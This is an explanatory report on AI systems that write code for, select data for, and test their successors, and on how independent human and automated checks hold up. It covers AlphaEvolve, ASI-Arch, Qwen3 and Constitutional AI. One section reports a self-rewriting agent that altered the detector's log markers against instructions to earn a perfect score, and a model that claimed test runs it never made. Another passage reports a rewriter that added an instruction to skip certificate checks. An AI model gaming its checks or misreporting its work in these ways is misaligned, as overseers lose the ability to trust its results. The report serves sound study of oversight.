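# AI systems that design, select data for and test their successors, and what becomes of independent human checks

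## How an earlier model takes part in building a later one

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions, write software and use tools. AI companies increasingly use their existing models to help build new ones. An existing model (the predecessor) writes training code, produces and sorts training data, and builds or marks the tests for a later model (the successor). The development loop is the repeated cycle of designing, training, testing and releasing models, in which one model helps make the next.

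Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a short history of this recent practice at the company in *When AI builds itself*. Staff wrote their own code from 2021 to 2023, then began copying in snippets from early chatbots. From 2025, agents (models that can act on a computer over many steps) wrote and edited whole files. Agents now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. This development could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

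A flaw in a predecessor can pass into its successor, and the predecessor may also have written or marked the test that should have caught it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a working agent and its own method of rewriting. Some tasks in a deliberately poisoned benchmark used self-signed security certificates, and the rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the check that confirms a website's identity. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks from outside the benchmark, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A person could find this flaw by reading the instructions, but a flaw passed through training data into a network's internal numbers would be much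 harder to find.

### The steps of development and the four roles

Work on a new model starts with its architecture and its training code. The architecture is how many layers the network has and how they connect. The training code feeds text through the network, measures how wrong its predictions are and adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the network has learned. Earlier models now write and tune much of this code. At each release, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting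 code is and does not carry over to real training runs. People also set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, and Claude searched for ways to reach that goal.

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of learning from text, requires gathering the text, removing what is useless or harmful, and deciding how much of each kind to include. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with example answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for attempts that score well. An earlier model can write the examples, invent the tasks and assign the rewards. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock-market listing, said it increasingly uses Claude to run experiments, generate and process training data, and automate evaluations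 and safety audits.

Evaluation tests what the trained model can do and how it behaves. An earlier model can take part as a model judge, meaning that it scores the new model's output or behaviour. People keep the most control over the next step, the decision to release the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether a system goes ahead.

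At each of these steps, a person or a machine must fill each of four roles. The proposer puts forward a candidate, such as a code change or a batch of data. The scorer applies a scoring rule, a fixed procedure that turns a result into a number for comparing candidates. The selector picks the candidate that goes forward. A fourth party can overrule the outcome. An override is a person's decision to reject or change what a machine recommends or does.

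| Step | Proposing | Scoring | Selecting | Overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training code | Write a change to the network or its code | Measure speed, correctness and prediction error in trial runs | Choose the changes that enter the main run | Refuse a change or undo it |
| Pre-training data | Collect, clean or write text | Rate documents, or train small trial models on them | Set the mixture | Remove a source or a batch |
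| Post-training | Write examples, tasks and reward rules | Mark the model's attempts | Keep some examples and trained versions, drop others | Change the rules or stop the run |
| Evaluation | Write test questions and tasks | Mark the results | Decide which tests count | Throw out a faulty test or order a new one |
| Release | Recommend a version and its safeguards | Compare results with the company's risk thresholds | Choose the version and the terms of access | Delay or cancel |

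Pu and colleagues divide the improvement cycle similarly, into diagnosing a limitation, generating candidate revisions, evaluating them and implementing the accepted ones. Their cycle has no separate stage for overruling, though they note that human approval may remain part of it. They list the independence of evaluation among the open problems.

One model can fill several roles at once. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the codebase before they merge, and Claude also wrote most of those changes. Much of the overruling is automated too. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports from Anthropic's own figures that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform, and that an online monitor vetted every action before it ran, blocking about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000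 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person.

An override can also achieve less than its wording suggests. In August 2026, OpenAI confined its unreleased model Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The share for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restriction limited work on Astra, but the total amount of such training hardly changed.

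### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the thing it checks and of the other checks. Using a separate team or company does not guarantee this. Suppose one model writes a program, another reviews it, and both were trained on the same outdated manual. The first model then writes a faulty line and the second approves it, even if different companies run them. When two checks make mistakes on the same items more often than expected by chance, those mistakes are called correlated errors.

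Their cost is easy to calculate. Take a large set of faults and two checks, which miss a fault with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. For each check, write 1 when it misses and 0 when it catches. The average of these ones and zeros is $p_1$ for one check and $p_2$ for the other, and their standard deviations are $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$. Both checks miss exactly when the product of their two numbers is 1. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation $r$ times the two standard deviations. So

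$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Let each check miss 10% of faults. The product $p_1p_2$ is then 0.01 and the square root is 0.09.

- With $r = 0$, both miss 1% of faults, or 10 in every 1,000.
- With $r = 0.5$, both miss 5.5%, or 55 in every 1,000.
- With $r = 1$, both miss 10%, or 100 in every 1,000, and the additional check has caught nothing.

Since each outcome here is a plain yes or no, a correlation of zero is the same thing as full statistical independence for two checks. (With three or more, the misses have to be unrelated jointly as well as in pairs. And when the two miss rates differ, $r$ cannot reach 1, because both checks cannot miss more faults than the better one misses alone.)

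In the middle case, the two correlated checks together miss 5.5% of faults. The result is the same if one check still misses 10% but its partner is replaced by a poor reviewer who misses 55% of all faults, independently of the first check, since 0.10 × 0.55 is also 5.5%. A developer who adds a highly accurate model judge from the same model family, meaning models from one developer that share starting weights, training data or training methods, may therefore gain no more than from adding a mediocre check of a different kind. It is hard to measure how large $r$ is in practice because faults that every check missed go uncounted. To estimate it, a developer has to plant faults on purpose or wait for some to cause damage.

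Anthropic went back over the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai and estimated that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. Existing checks had let all of these bugs through, so catching a third would be a real gain, and it suggests that Claude does not miss all the same bugs as those checks. But human engineers had written the code, so the estimate does not apply to Claude reviewing code that Claude wrote, which is now usual at the company.

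### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Most of the available figures are self-reported. Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It counted only lines in production that it could trace to Claude; the company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. The stock-market filing gives a newer figure of more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define "contribution" or state how much of the code reaches production without human changes, and that Anthropic concedes third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics. The increase from 80% to 90% may therefore partly reflect a change in what was measured.

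The figures for output per engineer are open to the same doubt. Anthropic reported that the typical engineer's merged code in the second quarter of 2026 was 8 times the 2024 level, and said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. According to the filing, the average engineer's contribution in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to cover AI research as a whole, not only code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development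 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal work records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Because the models were rating their own family's work, the figures are better evidence that Claude's share grew than of how much it grew.

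OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch's six phases of research (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating). Use grew in all six, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. These are again OpenAI's own measurements,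 and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

Hours worked by agents at Anthropic passed human hours in March 2026. This comparison needs care, because Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same company data that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Anthropic also describes human code review as a new bottleneck.

METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. Staff had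 guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already faulted an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate of a twofold speedup. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

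That agrees with the broadest survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND. The survey found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, though this finding covers only what companies have made public. It also found no systematic reporting on what share of research AI performs, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that an AI proposed.

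## AlphaEvolve and the automated design of models and training code

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini models to improve computer programs by rewriting them. Some of the programs it has improved help to train Gemini, so Gemini models are working on the code used to train their successors. This case is easier to check than most because people write the scoring rule and a computer applies it the same way to every candidate program.

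The loop resembles selective breeding. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system in May of that year, describes it much as two later papers do, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026):

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a starting program that works but need not be good, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a score.
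2. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs from its archive and puts them into a prompt.
3. Gemini models propose changes. The fast Gemini Flash supplies many ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro supplies fewer, deeper ones.
4. The evaluator compiles, runs and scores each new program.
5. The top-ranked correct programs enter the archive, and the cycle returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve keeps a varied archive of programs, because a search that kept only the best one would soon be trying small variations on one idea. For instance, it evolves several populations separately, or keeps the best program of each length or complexity.

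### What AlphaEvolve changed in Gemini's training and in Google's chips

Training a language model consists largely of multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. A chip cannot do a large multiplication all at once, so a small routine called a kernel divides it into pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better division that made one important kernel in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its former time, a saving of 19%. If that saving came to 1% of total training time, the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the total, and no speedup of that kernel could have saved more than that.

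AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip, to remove unnecessary bits. The system's technical paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), describes the result as a functionally equivalent simplification. This kind of claim suits a machine proposer well because engineers can verify whether the new circuit gives the same outputs as the old one without trusting the model that suggested it. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average, and it sped up one version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%.

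A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. In that update, Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, said that a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit, apparently the one from 2025, had gone into the silicon of those chips. According to the update, AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a computer's fast memory should discard when full, work that had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Google Cloud opened the system to selected customers in December 2025 and, according to a note that Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) later added to their announcement, to all customers in July 2026. Similar loops do not require a large laboratory. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, left an agent to tune training code overnight.

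All the performance figures come from Google. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found the gains inside the company impressive but wrote that Google had released too little information for him to assess them. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he also asked for figures on the human time, number of attempts and computing power behind each result, including the failures. His request matters most for the mathematical results. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known answer in 13 of more than 50 problems, but Google DeepMind published the statements of only those 13, so readers cannot tell which kinds of problem it fails on.

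Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that such systems lead to an AI that builds its own successors. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he says that computers have refined their own performance for decades, and that true recursive self-improvement would also require a system to enhance its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in real settings. AlphaEvolve has now improved small parts of both the training and the hardware, but people chose those parts.

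### The work that people kept

People choose the problem AlphaEvolve works on and supply the evaluator, the rule that scores candidate programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls it the "fitness function", a term biologists use for what determines which variants survive. Writing the evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Experts often learn what a scoring rule left out only when the search returns a useless program that scores well. AlphaEvolve's need for such a rule distinguishes it from agents that attempt open-ended research, where nobody can fully specify a good result in advance.

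People also decide what to deploy. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that TPU designers validated the circuit change before it was added to a chip design. The scheduling rule was short, readable code that engineers could inspect and debug.

| Role | Who or what filled it |
|---|---|
| Proposing | Gemini models, from a person's starting program |
| Scoring | An automatic evaluator, which a person usually wrote |
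| Selecting | A fixed archive rule during the search; engineers at deployment |
| Overruling | Verification tests and the engineers responsible for the product |

Google DeepMind's two announcements do not include the number of AlphaEvolve's proposals that engineers rejected, so outsiders cannot work out the rejection rate or whether the engineers were right to reject them.

### Earlier architecture search and its random rival

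Machines were designing neural networks before language models could write useful code. In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published neural architecture search, in which one network proposes designs for another and learns from the accuracy each design reaches after training. People fixed the search space, meaning the available parts and the permitted ways of connecting them. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared methods of this kind with random search, which picks designs from the same space at random, and found that random search was competitive. The automated methods produced designs that worked, but much of the credit evidently belonged to the people who had defined a search space full of decent designs.

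The same doubt now applies to systems like AlphaEvolve. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested elaborate pipelines against two simple methods. One draws many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other shows the model some programs that ran successfully and asks for more. With the same budget, at least one of these methods matched or beat the purpose-built pipeline in every setting tested. Changing the search space helped more than changing the search method. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel is a real gain whatever search produced it, but these findings suggest that results depend mostly on the language model, the evaluator and how a person frames the problem, and that the evolutionary search adds less than one might expect from its complexity.

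### ASI-Arch and the claim to design whole architectures

A new kernel must give the same answers as the old one, only faster, but a new architecture gives different answers, and the only way to find out whether they are better is to train it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented ASI-Arch, a system that invents architectures, writes their code, trains them and studies the results, in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. They argue that it escapes the fixed search space of older methods and moves from automated optimisation to "automated innovation".

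ASI-Arch worked on linear attention. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each word draw on the words before it. In the standard version, the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a compressed memory instead, so computation grows only in proportion to the length. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design by human researchers, and ran 1,773 experiments on very small models of 20 million parameters.

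Of these candidates, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on the system's measures. The team retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, and 105 passed. It then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet across 14 accuracy tests, against 0.34 points for Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor in the comparison. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a broader system that also searches over training data and training algorithms, and reports the same totals of 1,773 rounds and 105 successes. It looks like another account of the same search, so it should not count as a replication.

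The scoring rule of ASI-Arch has three equal parts:

$$\text{Fitness}=\tfrac13\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}})+\text{judge}\right].$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{loss}}$ is the improvement in prediction error over DeltaNet and $\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}$ is the improvement on tests. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that compresses large gains so that no single measure dominates. The last part is a mark from a model judge for qualities such as efficiency, elegance and novelty. After about 900 experiments the first two parts had levelled off, and the judge's marks counted for more in ranking the candidates. Xu and colleagues intended this, and they report that the marks rose steadily throughout. This rise could mean that the designs were getting better or that they were getting closer to what the judge favours.

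The judge may be unreliable for two reasons. Its instructions fixed DeltaNet at 5 on a 10-point scale and Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed relative, at 10, yet Gated DeltaNet averaged 0.58 points below DeltaNet in the final comparison. In the parts of the main search that the team describes, it names only two models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, so the proposer and judge probably came from the same model family.

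The system's originality is also debatable. A language model classified the origins of the system's design ideas and traced 51.7% to a library of about 100 human research papers, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to original invention. Among the 105 successful designs, the share classed as original fell to 6.6%. The best designs mostly combined familiar gates, which control how information flows, and convolutions, which mix neighbouring words. This is respectable engineering, and some of it carried over to other architectures. Rules that the system derived from its best designs raised the average score of GLA, another linear-attention model, by 2.05 points, but added only 0.35 to Mamba2 and 0.14 to a third family.

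The five finalists processed text 18% to 32% more slowly in training than DeltaNet, and their peak memory use was 42% to 99% higher. All models were trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet could have been trained on roughly 20% to 50% more in the time the finalists needed. The headline figures do not show whether the new designs would still outperform DeltaNet with equal training time.

Despite the phrase "without human intervention", people chose the problem, the baseline and the scoring rule in this study, and the team decided which surviving candidates to test at larger scale. GPT-5.5 was able to replace the team in one job, compiling the library of research papers. A shorter search using its library reached a best score of 2.55, against 2.52 and 2.43 in two runs that used the human library. The difference between 2.55 and 2.52 is smaller than the gap between the two human-library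 runs, so GPT-5.5's library did about as well.

### How luck picks a winner

The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is that one will get an impressive score by luck. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and a short test measures each with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The errors could come from the random numbers that start each training run, or from having few test questions.

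For one design to look 1.6 points better than it is, its error has to be 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The chance of this is about 0.00069, or one in 1,450. But there are 1,000 designs, and the chance that none of them is so lucky is

$$(1-0.00069)^{1000}\approx 0.50.$$

In half of all such searches, the winner looks at least 1.6 points better than it is. On average, its score is inflated by 1.62 points, or 3.24 standard deviations. If the developer tests the winner again with fresh randomness, its expected advantage over the other designs is zero, because it was never better than they were.

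| Equal designs tried | Average false lead of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 points |
| 100 | 1.25 points |
| 1,000 | 1.62 points |
| 10,000 | 1.93 points |

Cutting the number of candidates helps only slowly, as the table shows. Halving the noise halves the false lead.

Real designs differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually real. If true quality also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation $\tau$, and the test's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, then on average

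$$\text{true lead}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\text{measured lead},$$

where both leads are distances above the average design. If the designs vary by 0.5 points and the test also errs by 0.5 points, half the lead disappears on a fresh test. When late candidates resemble each other closely, as they tend to do after a long search, $\tau$ shrinks and most of the lead is noise.

ASI-Arch has a partial defence against this. The team retrained surviving designs at a larger size, so luck in the first training run did not carry over. About 70% of the designs retrained at 340 million parameters beat DeltaNet. Designs that were only as good as DeltaNet would have done so about half the time, unless DeltaNet's own score was unluckily low. But the team used the same development tests at every stage. The five finalists' average gain fell from 0.77 points on those tests to 0.29 on six new ones.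 The overall winner, FusionGatedFIRNet, led DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the development tests but by only 0.25 on the new ones.

That drop is consistent with selection on noise but does not prove it. Mamba2, which the search did not choose, also fell on the new tests, from 0.71 points above DeltaNet to 0.13 below, so those tests may simply have been less favourable to DeltaNet's rivals. The results table gives no margins of error, and small changes in the scores could matter. Scores on QA4MRE, one of the new tests, move in steps of 0.83 points, which implies 120 questions, and about two of those questions would shift the six-test average by the whole 0.29 points. The best of five results is also selected for being high, so the plain average of all five finalists is a useful comparison. Across the 14 tests, that average is 0.56 points above DeltaNet, still more than Mamba2's 0.34, but the margin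 is modest and repeated training runs could confirm or erase it.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a later search that evaluated far fewer designs, only 63, and selected the highest scorer, Context-First DeltaNet. This design adds a second, simpler memory that learns first and leaves the main memory to fit the remaining error. If all 63 designs were equally good and their scores had the same 0.5-point noise, the top score would still be about 1.2 points too high on average. The team therefore trained the design again at about 1.3 billion parameters, alongside its human-designed rivals, and reports that it remained effective.

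*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measured case of a lead that shrinks on a fuller test. It describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving the change beneficial; the Darwin version tests changes instead. The language model inside stays fixed, while the tools and working methods around it evolve. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 38.0% of a 50-task sample from Polyglot, a programming benchmark, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent, which had not been selected for its score, solved 14.0% of the sample and 14.2% of the full benchmark. The improvement was therefore real and large, but it was 24 percentage points on the sample and 16.5 on the full benchmark, which is the better estimate.

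### An agent that removed the evidence

Fresh tests will not catch a candidate that has tampered with the test. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different goal, which was to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that powered the agent. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call as plain text. It would report that it had run a set of tests, and even print a list of passes, when it had run nothing.

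To measure the fault, the team had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever it used a real tool. Markers in the model's own text showed that the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three programming tasks. For each task, it earned up to 1 point for a log free of invented calls, and after that up to 1 more for using real tools in every call to the model, so a perfect average was 2.0.

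In a run of 150 rounds, agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2.0 without evading the detector for invented tool calls. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried ways of dealing with the fault, such as deleting claims of tool use when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers that the detector looked for with a different log format, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector found no markers and awarded full marks, although the model could still invent tool calls.

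The team had hidden the detection function from the agent while it was rewriting itself, because agents gamed the score more often when they could see the function. But the code that wrote the markers was inside the program the agent could edit, so the agent could still change the scorer's input. An automatic selector would have ranked agent 114 first, ahead of agent 96, which had not gamed the score. The people running the experiment rejected that ranking. In this case it is easy to tell that they were right, because anyone can compare the altered code with the previous version and see that the markers are missing.

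Rerunning the same scoring rule would have given agent 114 another 2.0. A retest exposes a lucky score because the two tests' errors are unrelated, but tampering causes the same error in both. A check for tampering has to use evidence the agent did not control, such as the computer's own record of which commands ran.

A larger search does not help either when the score is wrong. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model agents that generate several variants of themselves, keep the best and choose how many to try. More variants bring faster progress when the evaluation target is sound, but when it is mistaken they lead the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while measured performance keeps rising. Lo and Zhao assume that the target was wrong from the start, whereas agent 114 broke a detector that had been working. The practical danger is similar, because a developer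 who watches only the score sees steady improvement in both cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring designs in which a part of the system that the agent cannot modify can evaluate the rest and halt it.

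## Training data chosen and written by an earlier model

An earlier model's influence on training data is harder to trace than its changes to training code, which engineers can compare with the old version line by line. A large model learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more text than any group of people could read, so developers rely on earlier models to sort, rewrite and add to it.

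An earlier model can shape its successor's training data by scoring web pages for a filter, rewriting existing documents, and writing new tasks with their answers. It can also provide preference labels, which record the better of two responses and used to come from people.

### Scoring and rewriting web pages

Most text for pre-training comes from crawls of the public web, which contain a great deal of spam and advertising. Judging billions of pages with a large model would cost too much, so developers usually have it judge a sample and train a much smaller model to copy its judgements. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English-French models, gives a typical example. The developers asked Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, to label pages as low, medium or high quality by criteria such as correct grammar. They then trained a small classifier to predict the labels. The classifier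 handles 20,000 documents per second, so it could process a billion in about 14 hours.

The classifier trades some accuracy for this speed. It reads at most 512 tokens of each document, and its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 75%. A page can therefore be rated wrongly either because Llama misjudges pages of its type or because the classifier fails to copy Llama's judgement.

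The developer must also choose a cut-off score. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) found that different models keep different amounts of text at the same cut-off, because some give higher scores than others.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that Nvidia's quality classifiers gave high scores to some uninformative translated pages, such as everyday conversations and advertisements. Staff noticed this only after they had begun training the Nemotron 3 Nano model. Before releasing the dataset, they ran another filter, also built on a language model, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens. In an internal comparison, the cleaned data led to slightly better benchmark scores. Overriding the classifiers therefore seems to have been right, but the correction came too late for the model already in training.

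Besides filtering training text, an earlier model can rewrite it to help its successor use the knowledge it contains. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a previous experiment in the same series, in which a model often could not answer questions using knowledge it had been trained on in identical wording, even 100 times. It could when the training text expressed the same knowledge in varied forms. A predecessor can easily produce such variations.

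Training on model output can also cause model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy as each generation learns from the output of the last. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes two precautions. The developers mix rewritten text with original web pages, and they always give the model a real page to rephrase instead of repeatedly prompting it with the same instruction. These precautions preserve variety but do not remove errors that the rewriting model introduces into a page.

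### Constitutional AI and preference labels from a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A second network, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward for training the assistant. The method typically needs tens of thousands of human labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, showed that a model could supply the labels about harmfulness. Their procedure at Anthropic had five steps:

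1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. The assistant criticises its answer in the light of a written principle and rewrites it. This step repeats several times, with principles drawn at random.
3. The researchers train a pre-trained model on the final revisions.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chooses the better one according to a principle.
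5. A preference model learns from these choices, and from human choices about helpfulness, and then provides the reward for reinforcement learning.

In one example, the assistant first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised its answer because doing this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and revised it to advise against the idea.

The researchers first tested whether models could tell better answers from worse ones, using 438 pairs of answers. They wrote 217 of the pairs for the study because models already scored well over 90% on the older 221. Large models that reasoned step by step came close to preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. People had decided which answer in each pair was better, so the result did not depend on one model approving another's choices.

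People still did several jobs in the procedure. They wrote roughly ten principles, which Bai and colleagues admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way, and they supplied all the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers also compared the finished assistants, and preferred the one trained with AI labels to those trained with earlier human labels for harmfulness. Because the crowdworkers had not produced the AI labels, their comparisons were a fairly independent check on those labels.

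However, the crowdworkers' instructions had changed. In the earlier work, they had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. For the new comparison, the researchers told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Some of the new assistant's advantage may therefore come from a better description of what Anthropic wanted, which human labellers could also have followed.

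Bai and colleagues argue that a short list of principles makes the aims of training easier to inspect, because nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. They also warn that the method automates decisions further and could obscure them. A model still has to interpret the principles in each case, and a model judge may favour answers from models in its own family. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds that developers use similar written criteria to train recent models. DeepSeek-V4's training, for instance, uses a model to assign rewards on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Developers often document these practices only in part.

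### How Qwen2.5 models helped to make Qwen3

Qwen3 is a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) documents in unusual detail how the previous generation, Qwen2.5, helped prepare data for almost every stage of Qwen3's training.

Pre-training for Qwen3 used about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. A version of Qwen2.5 that can read images extracted text from PDF-like documents, and Qwen2.5 cleaned it up, adding trillions of tokens. Qwen2.5 and its specialised versions for mathematics and code wrote trillions more, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code snippets. If "trillions" means at least two trillion each time, earlier Qwen models revised or wrote more than a tenth of the total.

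The Qwen team used an annotation system to label over 30 trillion tokens for qualities such as educational value, subject and safety, but does not identify the model behind the system. Developers commonly decide how much data to take from each source, but the Qwen team used the labels to choose individual examples. It trained small models on different selections and used their results to choose the final mixture.

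Post-training began with problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct removed questions whose answers were hard to verify and those it could answer correctly without step-by-step reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from the same team, wrote several solutions to each remaining question. Filters then removed solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed. Reinforcement learning on reasoning used only 3,995 questions, each with a way to check the answer. A later stage covered more than 20 kinds of task, with rewards from fixed rules, from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and from a model trained on human preferences.

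| Role | Pre-training data | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Web pages and PDFs; Qwen2.5 models | QwQ-32B, and Qwen3 itself at a later stage |
| Scoring | The annotation system; trial runs of small models | Fixed rules, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a reward model trained on human preferences |
| Selecting | The mixture that worked best in trial runs | Filters, then a careful choice of a small subset |
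| Overruling | No procedure described | Human annotators, on questions that QwQ-32B kept failing |

Human annotators looked at the questions that QwQ-32B consistently failed to solve correctly. This is a sensible use of scarce human time, since repeated failure may mean that the reference answer is wrong. But if the reference answer is wrong and QwQ-32B makes the same mistake, its solution counts as correct and the annotators never see it.

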